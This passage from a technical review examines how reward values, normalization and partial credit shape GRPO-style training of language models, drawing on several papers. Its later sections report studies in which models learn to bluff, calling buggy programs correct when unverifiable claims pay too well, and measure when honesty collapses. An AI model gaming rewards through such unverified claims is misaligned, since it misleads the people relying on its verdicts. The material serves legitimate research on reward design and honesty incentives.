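where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If every gradient since the start of the run is $k$ times larger, $\hat m$ grows by $k$ and $\hat v$ by $k^2$, and $k$ cancels except in the small constant $\epsilon$. *CreditFilter* (2026) states this as a lemma, with the conditions that gradient clipping is inactive and $\epsilon$ is negligible. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) works out when $\epsilon$ stops being negligible: when it is as large as $\sqrt{\hat v}$. Below that point, the step shrinks in proportion to the scale. The default $\epsilon$ in PyTorch, a common training library, is $10^{-8}$. If a gradient of norm 0.1 is spread evenly over 7 billion parameters, a typical entry is about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the reward scale would have to fall more than a hundredfold to reach it. Real gradients are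 uneven, and some parameters would reach it sooner.

The cancellation also fails temporarily if the reward scale changes during a run. *CreditFilter* gives a formula for this effect on a parameter with a constant gradient. With Adam's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, if rewards become ten times larger after 1,000 updates, the steps are 4.3 times their old size after ten more updates, 2.6 times after a hundred and 1.2 times after a thousand. Raising rewards partway through training therefore acts partly as a temporary increase in the learning rate.

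Gradient clipping makes even a constant reward scale affect training. According to *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025), every language-model pipeline uses some form of clipping. The usual form shrinks any gradient whose overall norm exceeds a threshold, and it acts on the raw gradient before Adam computes its averages, as the update equations in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) show. A large reward scale pushes more gradients over the threshold, which reduces the differences between batches with large and small gradients. For example, with a threshold of 1, two batches with gradient norms of 0.05 and 0.3 are not clipped, and the second counts six times as much as the first. If the rewards are ten times larger, the norms become 0.5 and 3, clipping reduces the 3 to 1, and the second batch counts only twice as much.

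GRPO also clips the probability ratio, but *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that multiplying an advantage by a positive number does not change the ratios at which this clipping starts.

These results imply that reward scale has little effect in many current runs. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, lists AdamW, rewards of 1 and 0, a gradient threshold of 1.0 and no KL penalty. With these settings, multiplying all rewards by a constant would affect training mainly through gradient clipping, even if the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

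### Reward scale against the KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the scale has a lasting meaning. For a single prompt, the objective is $\sum_y \pi(y) r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, and the probabilities must sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ equal to a constant $\mu$ (the multiplier for that constraint) gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \mu
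\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective is concave, so this is its only maximum. Rewards and β appear only as the ratio $r/\beta$: doubling every reward gives the same optimum as halving β. An offset multiplies every term by the same factor, and $Z$ absorbs it. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use the same formula and point out that the offset can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the optimum.

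For a binary reward of scale $\Delta$, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and β is 1, the optimal model succeeds 23% of the time with a reward of 1 and 45% with a reward of 2. Actual penalties are far weaker. At DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{25}$, about 70 billion, so the optimal model solves practically every prompt that the reference model can solve at all. The formula also assumes that the probability of each answer can change independently, while a real model shares its parameters across prompts and stops training long before the optimum. When β is this small, it probably matters more for the path of training than for its theoretical end point.

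Generous partial credit can change what the model should converge to, even with unlimited training. Under the formula, the odds of a correct answer relative to a partly correct one are multiplied by $e^{(1-u)\Delta/\beta}$. For the earlier prompt with 1% correct and 20% partly correct answers, suppose Δ = 1 and β = 0.04. At u = 0.5 the factor is about 270,000, and nearly all of the optimal model's answers are correct. At u = 0.9 the factor is only 12, and about 38% are correct, with almost all of the rest partly correct.

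Under GRPO's normalization, doubling the rewards is no longer equivalent to halving β, because normalization cancels the doubling, while halving β still weakens the penalty. Normalization also changes the balance between prompts. In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) study a bound on how much a prompt can improve. With raw rewards, the bound's leading term is $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, where $p$ is the prompt's pass rate. After normalization it is $1/(2\beta^2)$ for every prompt, and they conclude that normalization makes prompts about equally learnable. But this expansion in powers of 1/β is accurate only when β is large compared with the rewards. At β = 0.04 and a pass rate of 50%, the normalized leading term is 312, while the exact divergence between the starting model and the optimum is about 24. The exact divergence also still depends on the pass rate, rising to about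 73 at a pass rate of 10%.

### The weight of each prompt

Reward values also interact with difficulty, even when every prompt pays the same. Consider a large group with pass rate $p$ and rewards of 1 and 0. After subtraction of the mean, each correct answer has an advantage of $1-p$, and correct answers make up a share $p$ of the group, for a total weight of $p(1-p)$. Wrong answers have an advantage of $-p$ and a share of $1-p$, for a total of the same size and opposite sign. The update is therefore

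$$p(1-p)\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over correct and wrong answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which leaves a weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

Bay and Yearick prove an exact version for any group size. Under GRPO, the weight is the standard deviation of the sampled group's own rewards. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the weight is the square of that value. Because small groups are often all correct or all wrong, the average weight is lower than the large-group value. The last column below shows the average weight their result gives for groups of eight.

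| Pass rate | Raw rewards | Normalized, large groups | Normalized, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.026 |

With raw rewards, a prompt with a 50% pass rate has 2.8 times the weight of a prompt with a 10% pass rate. Normalization reduces that ratio to 1.7 in large groups but only to 2.2 in groups of eight. When the 50% prompt is compared with a 1% prompt, normalization reduces the ratio from 25 to 5 in very large groups but only to about 18 in groups of eight, because nearly all of the 1% prompt's groups of eight contain no correct answer. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs a group of 69 to reach 95% of its large-group weight, while a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs a group of 11.

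They also applied the weights to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. Normalization raised the share of the gradient that falls on extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. These figures account only for the weights, not for the difference $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$, whose size can also vary between prompts and depends on the model.

The weight remains when the probability ratios are clipped. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) rewrites the clipped GRPO objective as the group's standard deviation times the gap between the average clipped ratios of correct and wrong answers.

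### Algorithms as transforms of the pass rate

Choosing a weight for each prompt amounts to choosing an objective. The gradient of the pass rate is $\nabla p = p(1-p)(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$, again averaging over many answers. Raw rewards therefore give an update of $\nabla p$. GRPO gives $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

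Davis and Recht, in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several algorithms for binary rewards follow this pattern, each increasing the average over prompts of some rising function $h(p)$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give a rule for recovering that function. If an algorithm puts weights $\omega_+(p)$ and $\omega_-(p)$ on the average gradients of correct and wrong answers, then

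$$h'(p) = \frac{\omega_+(p)}{p} + \frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}$$

The derivative is the reward that a plain policy gradient would need for a correct answer, with 0 for a wrong one, to produce the same update.

| Algorithm | Function it increases | Equivalent reward at p = 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards of 1 and 0 | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
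| Training on correct samples only, averaged | about $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO with variance in place of standard deviation | about $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |

So GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0 gives more weight to improvement on hard prompts than on middling ones, even though the reward values don't specify this. It gives the same extra weight to improvement on prompts the model has nearly mastered. Raising the success rate from 0% to 10% is worth 0.64 on the arcsine scale, as is raising it from 90% to 100%, while raising it from 45% to 55% is worth 0.20.

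Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions over the plain pass rate. With a single question, every increasing function of the pass rate has the same maximum. With many questions, the maximum is still the same if the model is flexible enough to answer them all correctly. They liken the choice to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better one varies by task. In a real run, finite training time and shared parameters force trade-offs between prompts, so the choice of function can matter. Davis and Recht say its practical effects are hard to guess.

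This interpretation requires stronger assumptions than the invariance proof. Thrampoulidis and colleagues take one update per batch of fresh rollouts, so probability ratios stay at 1 and clipping has no effect. They also omit the KL penalty and take the group size to infinity. With finite groups, the function changes shape, and it approaches the plain pass rate as the constant in GRPO's denominator grows.

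It also requires binary rewards. Suppose a prompt has probability $c$ of a correct answer and $q$ of a partly correct one, with rewards of 1, $u$ and 0 for correct, partly correct and wrong answers. In a large group the update is $\nabla(c + uq)/s$, where $s^2 = c + u^2 q - (c + uq)^2$. For this to be the gradient of some function of $c$ and $q$, the derivative of $1/s$ with respect to $q$ would have to equal $u$ times its derivative with respect to $c$. That requires $u^2 = u$, so $u$ must be 0 or 1. If partial credit is strictly between 0 and 1, normalized GRPO doesn't follow the gradient of any fixed function of the outcome probabilities. Without the division by $s$, it follows the gradient of the expected reward $c + uq$.

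### Higher rewards for harder prompts

Raising the reward for solving hard problems to direct training toward them has no effect under GRPO. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 3 on a hard prompt and 1 on an easy one. If one of four rollouts succeeds on each, the rewards are 3, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 0, and both groups have advantages of 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The multiplier cancels because all rollouts for a prompt share it, so it scales their differences from the group mean and the group's standard deviation equally.

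Matrenok and colleagues met this cancellation in a scheme derived from theory. They wanted to train for pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and proved that ordinary training with a KL penalty reaches the same optimum if a correct answer pays

$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}$$

where $p^*$ is the prompt's pass rate under the optimal model. For $k = 4$, that is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 2.9 at 10%, nearly a sixfold difference. Their appendix shows that standard GRPO discards it completely. The theory itself is sound, but it concerns the expected reward, which normalized GRPO does not maximize.

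The multiplier still affects training if it is applied after the division or if the algorithm skips the division, and methods built to favor hard prompts use both approaches. Dividing by one scale for the whole batch also preserves the multiplier. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on several versions of the same image and gives more weight to a version when the model answers the others correctly. It divides all advantages in the batch by a single number, because a separate scale for each group would cancel that weight. Adam doesn't cancel the weight either, because its running averages combine all prompts and remove only a factor common to them.

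Normalization removes only changes of scale and offset, so the effect of a nonlinear transformation remains. If the reward is the share of tests passed, squaring it changes rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 to 1, 0.25 and 0, which halves u. A binary reward has no intermediate value to move, so a transformation can't change it in this way.

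## Results that tie the right reward values to the model's success rate

Take again the group of four rollouts with one correct answer, one partly correct answer and two wrong ones, with rewards of 1, u, 0 and 0. The mean reward is (1 + u)/4, so before any division by the standard deviation the partly correct answer has an advantage of

$$u - \frac{1+u}{4} = \frac{3u-1}{4}$$

The partly correct answer's advantage is positive only when u exceeds one third, the same point where the sign changed earlier. At u = 0.5 the advantage is +0.125. At u = 0.2 the mean reward is 0.3, so the partly correct answer gets −0.1 and training makes it less likely, though the wrong answers get a lower advantage of −0.3. Normalization divides by a positive number, so it doesn't change these signs.

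The figure of one third comes from the other three rollouts, of which one is correct. If a group contains $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong answers, a partly correct answer has a positive advantage when

$$u > \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_w}$$

The right-hand side is the success rate among the rollouts that are not partly correct. A fixed u encourages partly correct answers while the model is weak and discourages them once it is strong. The switch comes when this success rate reaches u, which is 20% for u = 0.2 and 50% for u = 0.5. If 1% of the answers to a prompt are correct and 20% are partly correct, the rate is only 1.25%, so any u above 0.0125 reinforces partly correct answers.

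### Stalling on mediocre answers

An answer with a positive advantage can still lose probability if another answer gains faster. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyzes this competition in a simplified model with one prompt and a finite list of answers. Each answer y has a score $z(y)$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the basic version the answers have nothing in common, so an update to one answer's score leaves the other scores alone. Under the exact policy gradient with very small steps, the scores change at the rate

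$$\frac{d z(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the model's current average reward. An answer's score grows in proportion to its advantage and also to its probability, so a common mediocre answer can outrun a rare excellent one.

One simulation in the paper has five possible answers. The best has a reward of 1 and starts at 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 50%, and three bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the rest. The average reward is then exactly 0. The best answer's score grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre answer's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The best answer's probability actually falls at first, although no answer has a higher reward. In the simulation, the model concentrated on the mediocre answer and stagnated there. When the mediocre answer's reward was −1, like that of the bad answers, the model moved directly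 to the best one. (On the scale where the bad answers are 0 and the best is 1, this compares u = 0.9 with u = 0.)

The same formula gives a rough estimate for the prompt with 1% correct and 20% partly correct answers, if we treat each kind as a single answer. At u = 0.5, the partly correct answer's score initially grows almost nine times as fast as the correct answer's. At u = 0.2, it grows about three times as fast, and the two grow equally fast only at u = 0.07.

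The paper's main theorem bounds the time the model needs to get close to the best reward. Let $\pi_0$ be the best answer's starting probability. This time is at least a constant times $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ if the mediocre answer receives its true reward, but at most a constant times $\pi_0^{-1}$ if it receives the reward of a bad answer. The difference grows without limit as $\pi_0$ shrinks, so an "incorrect" reward for a mediocre answer can shorten training by any amount of time.

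Two details limit how much we can infer from the theorem about real runs. First, the exponents are close together, so apart from the constants, the proved ratio between the times is only $\pi_0^{-1/13}$, which is below 3 even when the best answer starts at one in a million. The true ratio may be larger, since the first time is a lower bound. Second, the theorem requires the best answer to have a starting probability below about 1.4% and the bad answers to total no more than 10%, which leaves at least 88% for the mediocre answer. The simulations suggest that stalling doesn't need such an extreme start.

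The theorem's conclusion can fail when the mediocre and the best answer have features in common, because raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. If the two are extremely similar, the model may even need a reward for the mediocre answer to reach the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay gets longer, and the model may never reach the best answer. Partial credit should therefore help more when it rewards a step toward the full solution than when it rewards an easier substitute.

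### Two constraints on one response

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to follow two writing constraints at once. The constraints came from IFBench, a set of instructions that a program can check. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward function gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO with 96 rollouts per prompt for 1,000 steps.

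When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often, either reward tended to work. The same contrast appeared in runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model.

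On the uneven pair, however, the all-or-nothing reward taught both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Even runs with the same seed diverged, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. The outcome depended on whether the model sampled enough fully correct responses early on, so the large groups probably helped. If 1% of responses are fully correct, about 62% of groups of 96 contain at least one, compared with 8% of groups of 8.

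The paper also reports counterexamples, in which partial credit taught both constraints quickly even though one started out far more likely than the other. The all-or-nothing reward also worked on one such pair but failed on another. One of these pairs combined the same verb-first constraint with counting from 10 to 50 in multiples of 7, so a large gap in starting probability doesn't by itself predict a stall. The researchers tried several pairs and reported those with representative behavior, so the experiments show that stalling happens but not how often.

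### Failed answers that beat their group

GRPO can reinforce a failed answer when every answer in a group fails but some get higher rewards than others, as with the wrong but boxed answers described earlier. In a group with rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1, the last answer gets a positive advantage because its reward is above the group average, which GRPO uses as its baseline. *CoRPO* treats this as a flaw in the baseline. In one early batch of its training runs, 18% of the rollouts were failed answers reinforced in this way.

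The proposed remedy keeps the reward values and changes the baseline to

$$b = \max(R_{\text{min\_correct}},\ \text{group mean})$$

where $R_{\text{min\_correct}}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct. With a threshold of 0, the four failed answers above get −2, −2, −2 and −1, so none has a positive advantage. Once the group's average passes the threshold, the baseline becomes the ordinary group mean again, and correct answers compete with each other. Applied to the opening example with u = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, the method gives the partly correct answer −0.1 instead of +0.125.

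*CoRPO* also ties the threshold to the success rate. It recommends a value near both the cutoff for correctness and the average reward on prompts of medium difficulty. A much higher threshold would make nearly all advantages negative and slow learning.

Despite the change in sign, *CoRPO* and the group mean give updates with the same average direction on a prompt where every group falls below the threshold, before any division by the standard deviation. This is because the new baseline is constant on such a prompt, and a constant baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. Strongly discouraging the worst failures still shifts probability toward the milder ones. The method can alter the noise in the updates, their effect after ratio clipping, and the average direction on prompts whose groups sometimes fall above the threshold and sometimes below it.

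The experiments trained a model to judge two candidate solutions to a problem. A third version always used the fixed threshold as its baseline. The scores below count a case as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

| Test | Group mean | Fixed threshold | *CoRPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, first candidate correct (as in training) | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Code, second candidate correct (as in training) | 86.3 | 89.5 | 86.3 |
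| Code, both wrong | 50.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Code, both correct | 89.6 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Mathematics, first candidate correct | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mathematics, second candidate correct | 81.4 | 87.1 | 81.4 |

Averaged over the four kinds of test that differ from the training task, *CoRPO* scored 3.6 points higher than the group-mean baseline, and the fixed threshold scored 6.3 points higher. Both scored nearly 2 points lower on the training task. *CoRPO* attributes its slower learning there to smaller advantages, since nobody had retuned the training settings for them. Smaller advantages also mean smaller updates, and the comparison can't separate the effect of update size from the effect of the advantages' signs.

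### The penalty for a wrong answer when the model may abstain

Some runs let the model answer "I don't know", an outcome between correct and wrong that the model can choose whenever it likes. Suppose a correct answer gets 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. This is better than 0 when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, set that fraction equal to $t$ and solve:

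$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, 75% needs a penalty of 3, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. With no penalty, guessing is never worse than abstaining. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trace the rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may reject an input, and credit Kalai and colleagues (2025) with stating it for language models.

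The formula is equivalent to the opening condition. The partial-credit ratio $u$ of an abstention is $(0+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which equals $t$. Abstaining raises the expected reward when $u$ exceeds the success rate of the answers the model would otherwise give.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model was right 70.1% of the time on the training problems, so the break-even penalty under the formula is 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They trained for 100 steps at four penalties around that value.

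| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Abstentions on held-out problems after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two seeds) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two seeds) |

The model abstained on 2% of problems before training. The third row only appears to be an exception. Answering initially gave less reward than abstaining, but the model's accuracy when it answered rose past 75% within 40 steps, after which answering gave more. At the highest penalty, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, below the 90% needed for answering to give more reward than abstaining, and it stopped answering.

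The formula predicted fairly well whether the model would keep answering, but the model did not learn to decide question by question. At the two lower penalties, it still answered most problems where its success rate was below the threshold. At the highest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Only the run at 2.93 showed some selectivity. In that run, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the rest. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a similar result from Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), where excessive abstention faded under one penalty but spread to every question under a harsher one.

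These runs used GRPO without standard-deviation normalization, but adding it would move the threshold. If one rollout in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, normalization gives a right answer +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whatever the penalty, so answering breaks even at 50% confidence. Bottman and Oblomkov report that Che and colleagues (2026) derived this effect for runs in which few rollouts answer.

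### Claims that no test can confirm

*Honesty Is a Race* mainly studies a reward for something the checker can't verify. A model reads a program and says whether it is correct. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and a test can confirm that input. No finite set of tests can confirm "correct", so a reward based on tests also goes to that verdict when the program has bugs the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov call a "correct" verdict on a buggy program a bluff, and a "buggy" verdict with an input an attempt.

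Let a bluff always pay $b$, let an attempt pay $r$ if its input works and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the share of attempts that work. In a group of $n$ rollouts with $k$ bluffs, the expected mean reward is $[kb + (n-k)pr]/n$. Subtracting it gives the expected advantages

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

Every group that contains both kinds of answer favors attempts on average if $pr > b$ and bluffs if $pr < b$, so the predicted threshold is $pr/b = 1$. On a scale where a failed attempt is 0 and a successful one is 1, a bluff has value $u = b/r$, so honesty again requires $u$ to be below the success rate $p$.

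Most of the experiments replaced programs with small logic problems in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. The model had to decide whether a goal follows from the facts. It could prove that the goal follows, or list everything that follows to show that the goal is missing. A checker can verify both, but the researchers gave a reward of $b$ for an unproved "derivable" to imitate the verdict "correct" on a program, which can't be confirmed. When they rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest.

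Honesty here means the share of buggy programs or underivable goals that the model correctly identifies, or the share of GSM8K problems it answers. A run survived if honesty ended at 60% or more, and collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. The researchers measured $p$ before reinforcement learning and ran each of seven conditions at several values of $pr/b$. The "sharpened" models had first trained with only the reward for valid proofs and lists.

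| Condition | p before training | Nearest ratio at which all runs collapsed | Nearest ratio at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, proofs of depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, proofs of depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Python bugs, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python bugs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
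| GSM8K with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a prediction with no fitted constants. The threshold's location is less certain, because although four of the six complete intervals contain 1, the two for code are wide and most of the endpoints rest on a single seed. The best evidence that $p$ matters is one comparison at the same payoffs, with $r/b$ = 1.39. The depth-3 model, at $p$ = 0.66, survived in none of three seeds, while its sharpened version, at $p$ = 0.77, survived in all three. Sharpening changed more than $p$, but the result is in the predicted direction, and it means that a payoff safe for one model or task can be unsafe for another.

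### The checker and the lottery

Two of the intervals in the table lie entirely below 1, which the simple comparison doesn't explain. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to improvement during training. Just below the threshold, bluffs begin to replace attempts, but the remaining attempts also get better, so $pr/b$ can rise past 1 before the attempts disappear.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that gave an honest verdict a reward of $r$ with probability equal to the model's original $p$, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The expected reward was the same at the start, but the lottery gave no extra reward for improvement.

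On the depth-2 problems at a ratio of 0.95, honesty under the checker fell in all four seeds and then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. Under the lottery, honesty ended at 1% or less in all four seeds. In the checker runs, the success rate measured on new problems rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07. Validity rose 12 points during training, with about 11 points coming from the model's improvement and 1 from its choosing easier problems.

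Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checked runs survived and two ended undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. The researchers also fitted a model of this competition to other runs and recorded its predictions for depth-3 problems at a ratio of 0.92 before those runs had finished. The model gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived. They ended between 20% and 47% honest, and the three lottery runs ended at 0.2% or below.

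This contrast is strong evidence that the average reward at the start does not determine the outcome. Near the threshold, whether improving also raises the reward can matter just as much.

### The pull of correct programs

The comparison of $pr$ with $b$ considers only buggy programs. Training also includes correct programs, and learning to answer "correct" on those makes the model more likely to answer "correct" on buggy ones too. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a correction for this effect.

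For program $i$, let $h_i$ be the probability that the model says "buggy". A group of $n$ rollouts pushes that verdict up or down by an expected amount of

$$(n-1)\,h_i(1-h_i)\times(\text{expected pay for "buggy"} - \text{expected pay for "correct"})$$

The factor $h_i(1-h_i)$ is largest when the model is equally likely to give either verdict and zero when it always gives the same one. The difference in reward is $p_i r - b$ on a buggy program and $-c$ on a correct one, where $c$ is the reward the model loses by wrongly saying "buggy".

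Let $W_t$ and $W_o$ be the sums of $h_i(1-h_i)$ over the buggy and the correct programs, and let $\tilde p$ be the average success rate on buggy programs, weighted by the same factor. Let $s$ measure how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. The net push toward honesty on buggy programs is then proportional to

$$W_t(\tilde p r - b) - s\,W_o c$$

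This is positive when

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{s\,W_o\,c}{W_t\,b}$$

The derivation assumes each step is small, replaces the individual interactions between programs with averages, and omits the division by the standard deviation.

For the Qwen coder, $s$ was 0.89 before training, so an update on a correct program carried over to buggy ones at almost full strength. The resulting κ was 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, honesty should rise from the first step only when $pr/b$ exceeds about 2.1. As the model learns the correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks, κ falls, and the threshold falls toward 1. Runs with $pr/b$ between 1 and 2.1 should therefore become less honest at first and more honest later.

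At a ratio of 1.25, the coder's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to 0% and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. An evaluation at step 30 would have shown a complete failure. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, which sets κ to 0, detection rose to 92% within 10 steps, but by step 30 the model called every program buggy, including the correct ones.

### The harm from paying too much

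The simple comparison implies that a larger reward for honest verdicts can only help. The interaction between programs implies a ceiling, because a strong push toward "buggy" on buggy programs also carries over to correct ones. Write $s'$ for the strength of that effect, relative to an update on another correct program. The correct programs start moving toward the wrong verdict when

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \frac{\kappa}{s\,s'}$$

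Based on the measured values, this ceiling is at a $pr/b$ of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models, barely above the point at which honesty rises from the start. The researchers then trained each model at ratios of 2 and 3. The table also lists u and the average of the two accuracies, which is the overall accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of buggy and correct programs.

| Model and ratio | u = b/r | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Average |
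|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, before training | – | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Coder, 1.25 | 0.59 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| Coder, 2 | 0.37 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| Coder, 3 | 0.24 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi, before training | – | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| Phi, 1.6 | 0.44 | 58% | 86% | 72% |
| Phi, 2 | 0.35 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi, 3 | 0.24 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, both models detected far more bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy. For the coder, the intermediate ratio gave clearly better overall accuracy. For Phi, the averages differ by no more than sampling error. Each row after training comes from one seed at step 100. No run used a ratio between 2 and 3, so the results are consistent with a ceiling near 2.2 but do not show exactly where it is.

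On Datalog the harm was small. The right verdict on derivable goals usually earned a reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for a bluff, so training preserved those answers. The calculated upper limit on the ratio for the depth-2 model was about 4, higher than any ratio tested. The safe range for one reward value therefore depends on the other values in the scheme as well as on the success rate.

Normalization would probably shift these thresholds too. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate from the measured success rates on depth-2 problems that dividing by the standard deviation would move the sign change from a $pr/b$ of about 1 to 0.77, where $r$ equals $b$. Groups whose attempts all succeed cause most of the shift, since their rewards differ only by $r - b$ and normalization enlarges that difference. Standard GRPO includes this division, but the researchers trained without it, so developers who use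 the standard version can't apply the threshold of 1 directly.

### Generous payment followed by a cut

Because $p$ rises and κ falls during training, a reward that would ruin the starting model may be safe later. Bottman and Oblomkov propose training first at a ratio above 1, with the checker in place, and then lowering the reward once the success rate is high enough to keep the new ratio above 1.

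One experiment tested this by training models on depth-2 problems for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then for 100 steps at lower payoffs that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. The success rate had risen to 0.87 by the time the payoffs were lowered, so the actual ratio was 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% at every later evaluation. In models trained at the lower payoffs from the start, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

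The gain was larger on depth-3 problems, where sharpening served as the generous phase. After the cut, honesty stayed at or above 67% in all three seeds and ended between 78% and 82%. Without the generous phase, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% across the three seeds and ended between 20% and 47%.

The rule for when to cut may be too cautious. In one depth-2 run, the generous phase used the lottery, so the success rate didn't improve, and the ratio after the cut was only 0.93. Honesty fell to 29% but recovered to 83% once the checker was in use. So training the model to attempt honest answers consistently may help even before its success rate rises.

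The comparisons are somewhat biased toward the schedule, because the models with a generous phase also trained for more steps in total. All the seeds at depth 3 also started from the same sharpened model. A larger limitation is that the researchers tested the schedule only on Datalog, where high payoffs did little damage and cutting them was hardly necessary. They did not test it on code, where a ratio of 3 made the models reject correct programs.

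## Controlled experiments that vary the reward values

By the algebra of GRPO, only the partial-credit ratio and the relative sizes of the summed reward components are worth varying. Without a baseline, the offset can matter too. Testing any of these requires at least two runs with the same model, data and algorithm but different rewards. Few papers report such runs, and most of those that do compare two to four rewards, with one run per reward.

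### Correctness against format in tool use

In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained small models to call software tools. Given a request and a list of tools, the model must write the right calls with the right parameters, or reply directly if no tool fits. The format reward is 1 if the response has the required fields in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3, depending on how much of the reference call the response reproduces. They trained the models with GRPO for about 110 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty.

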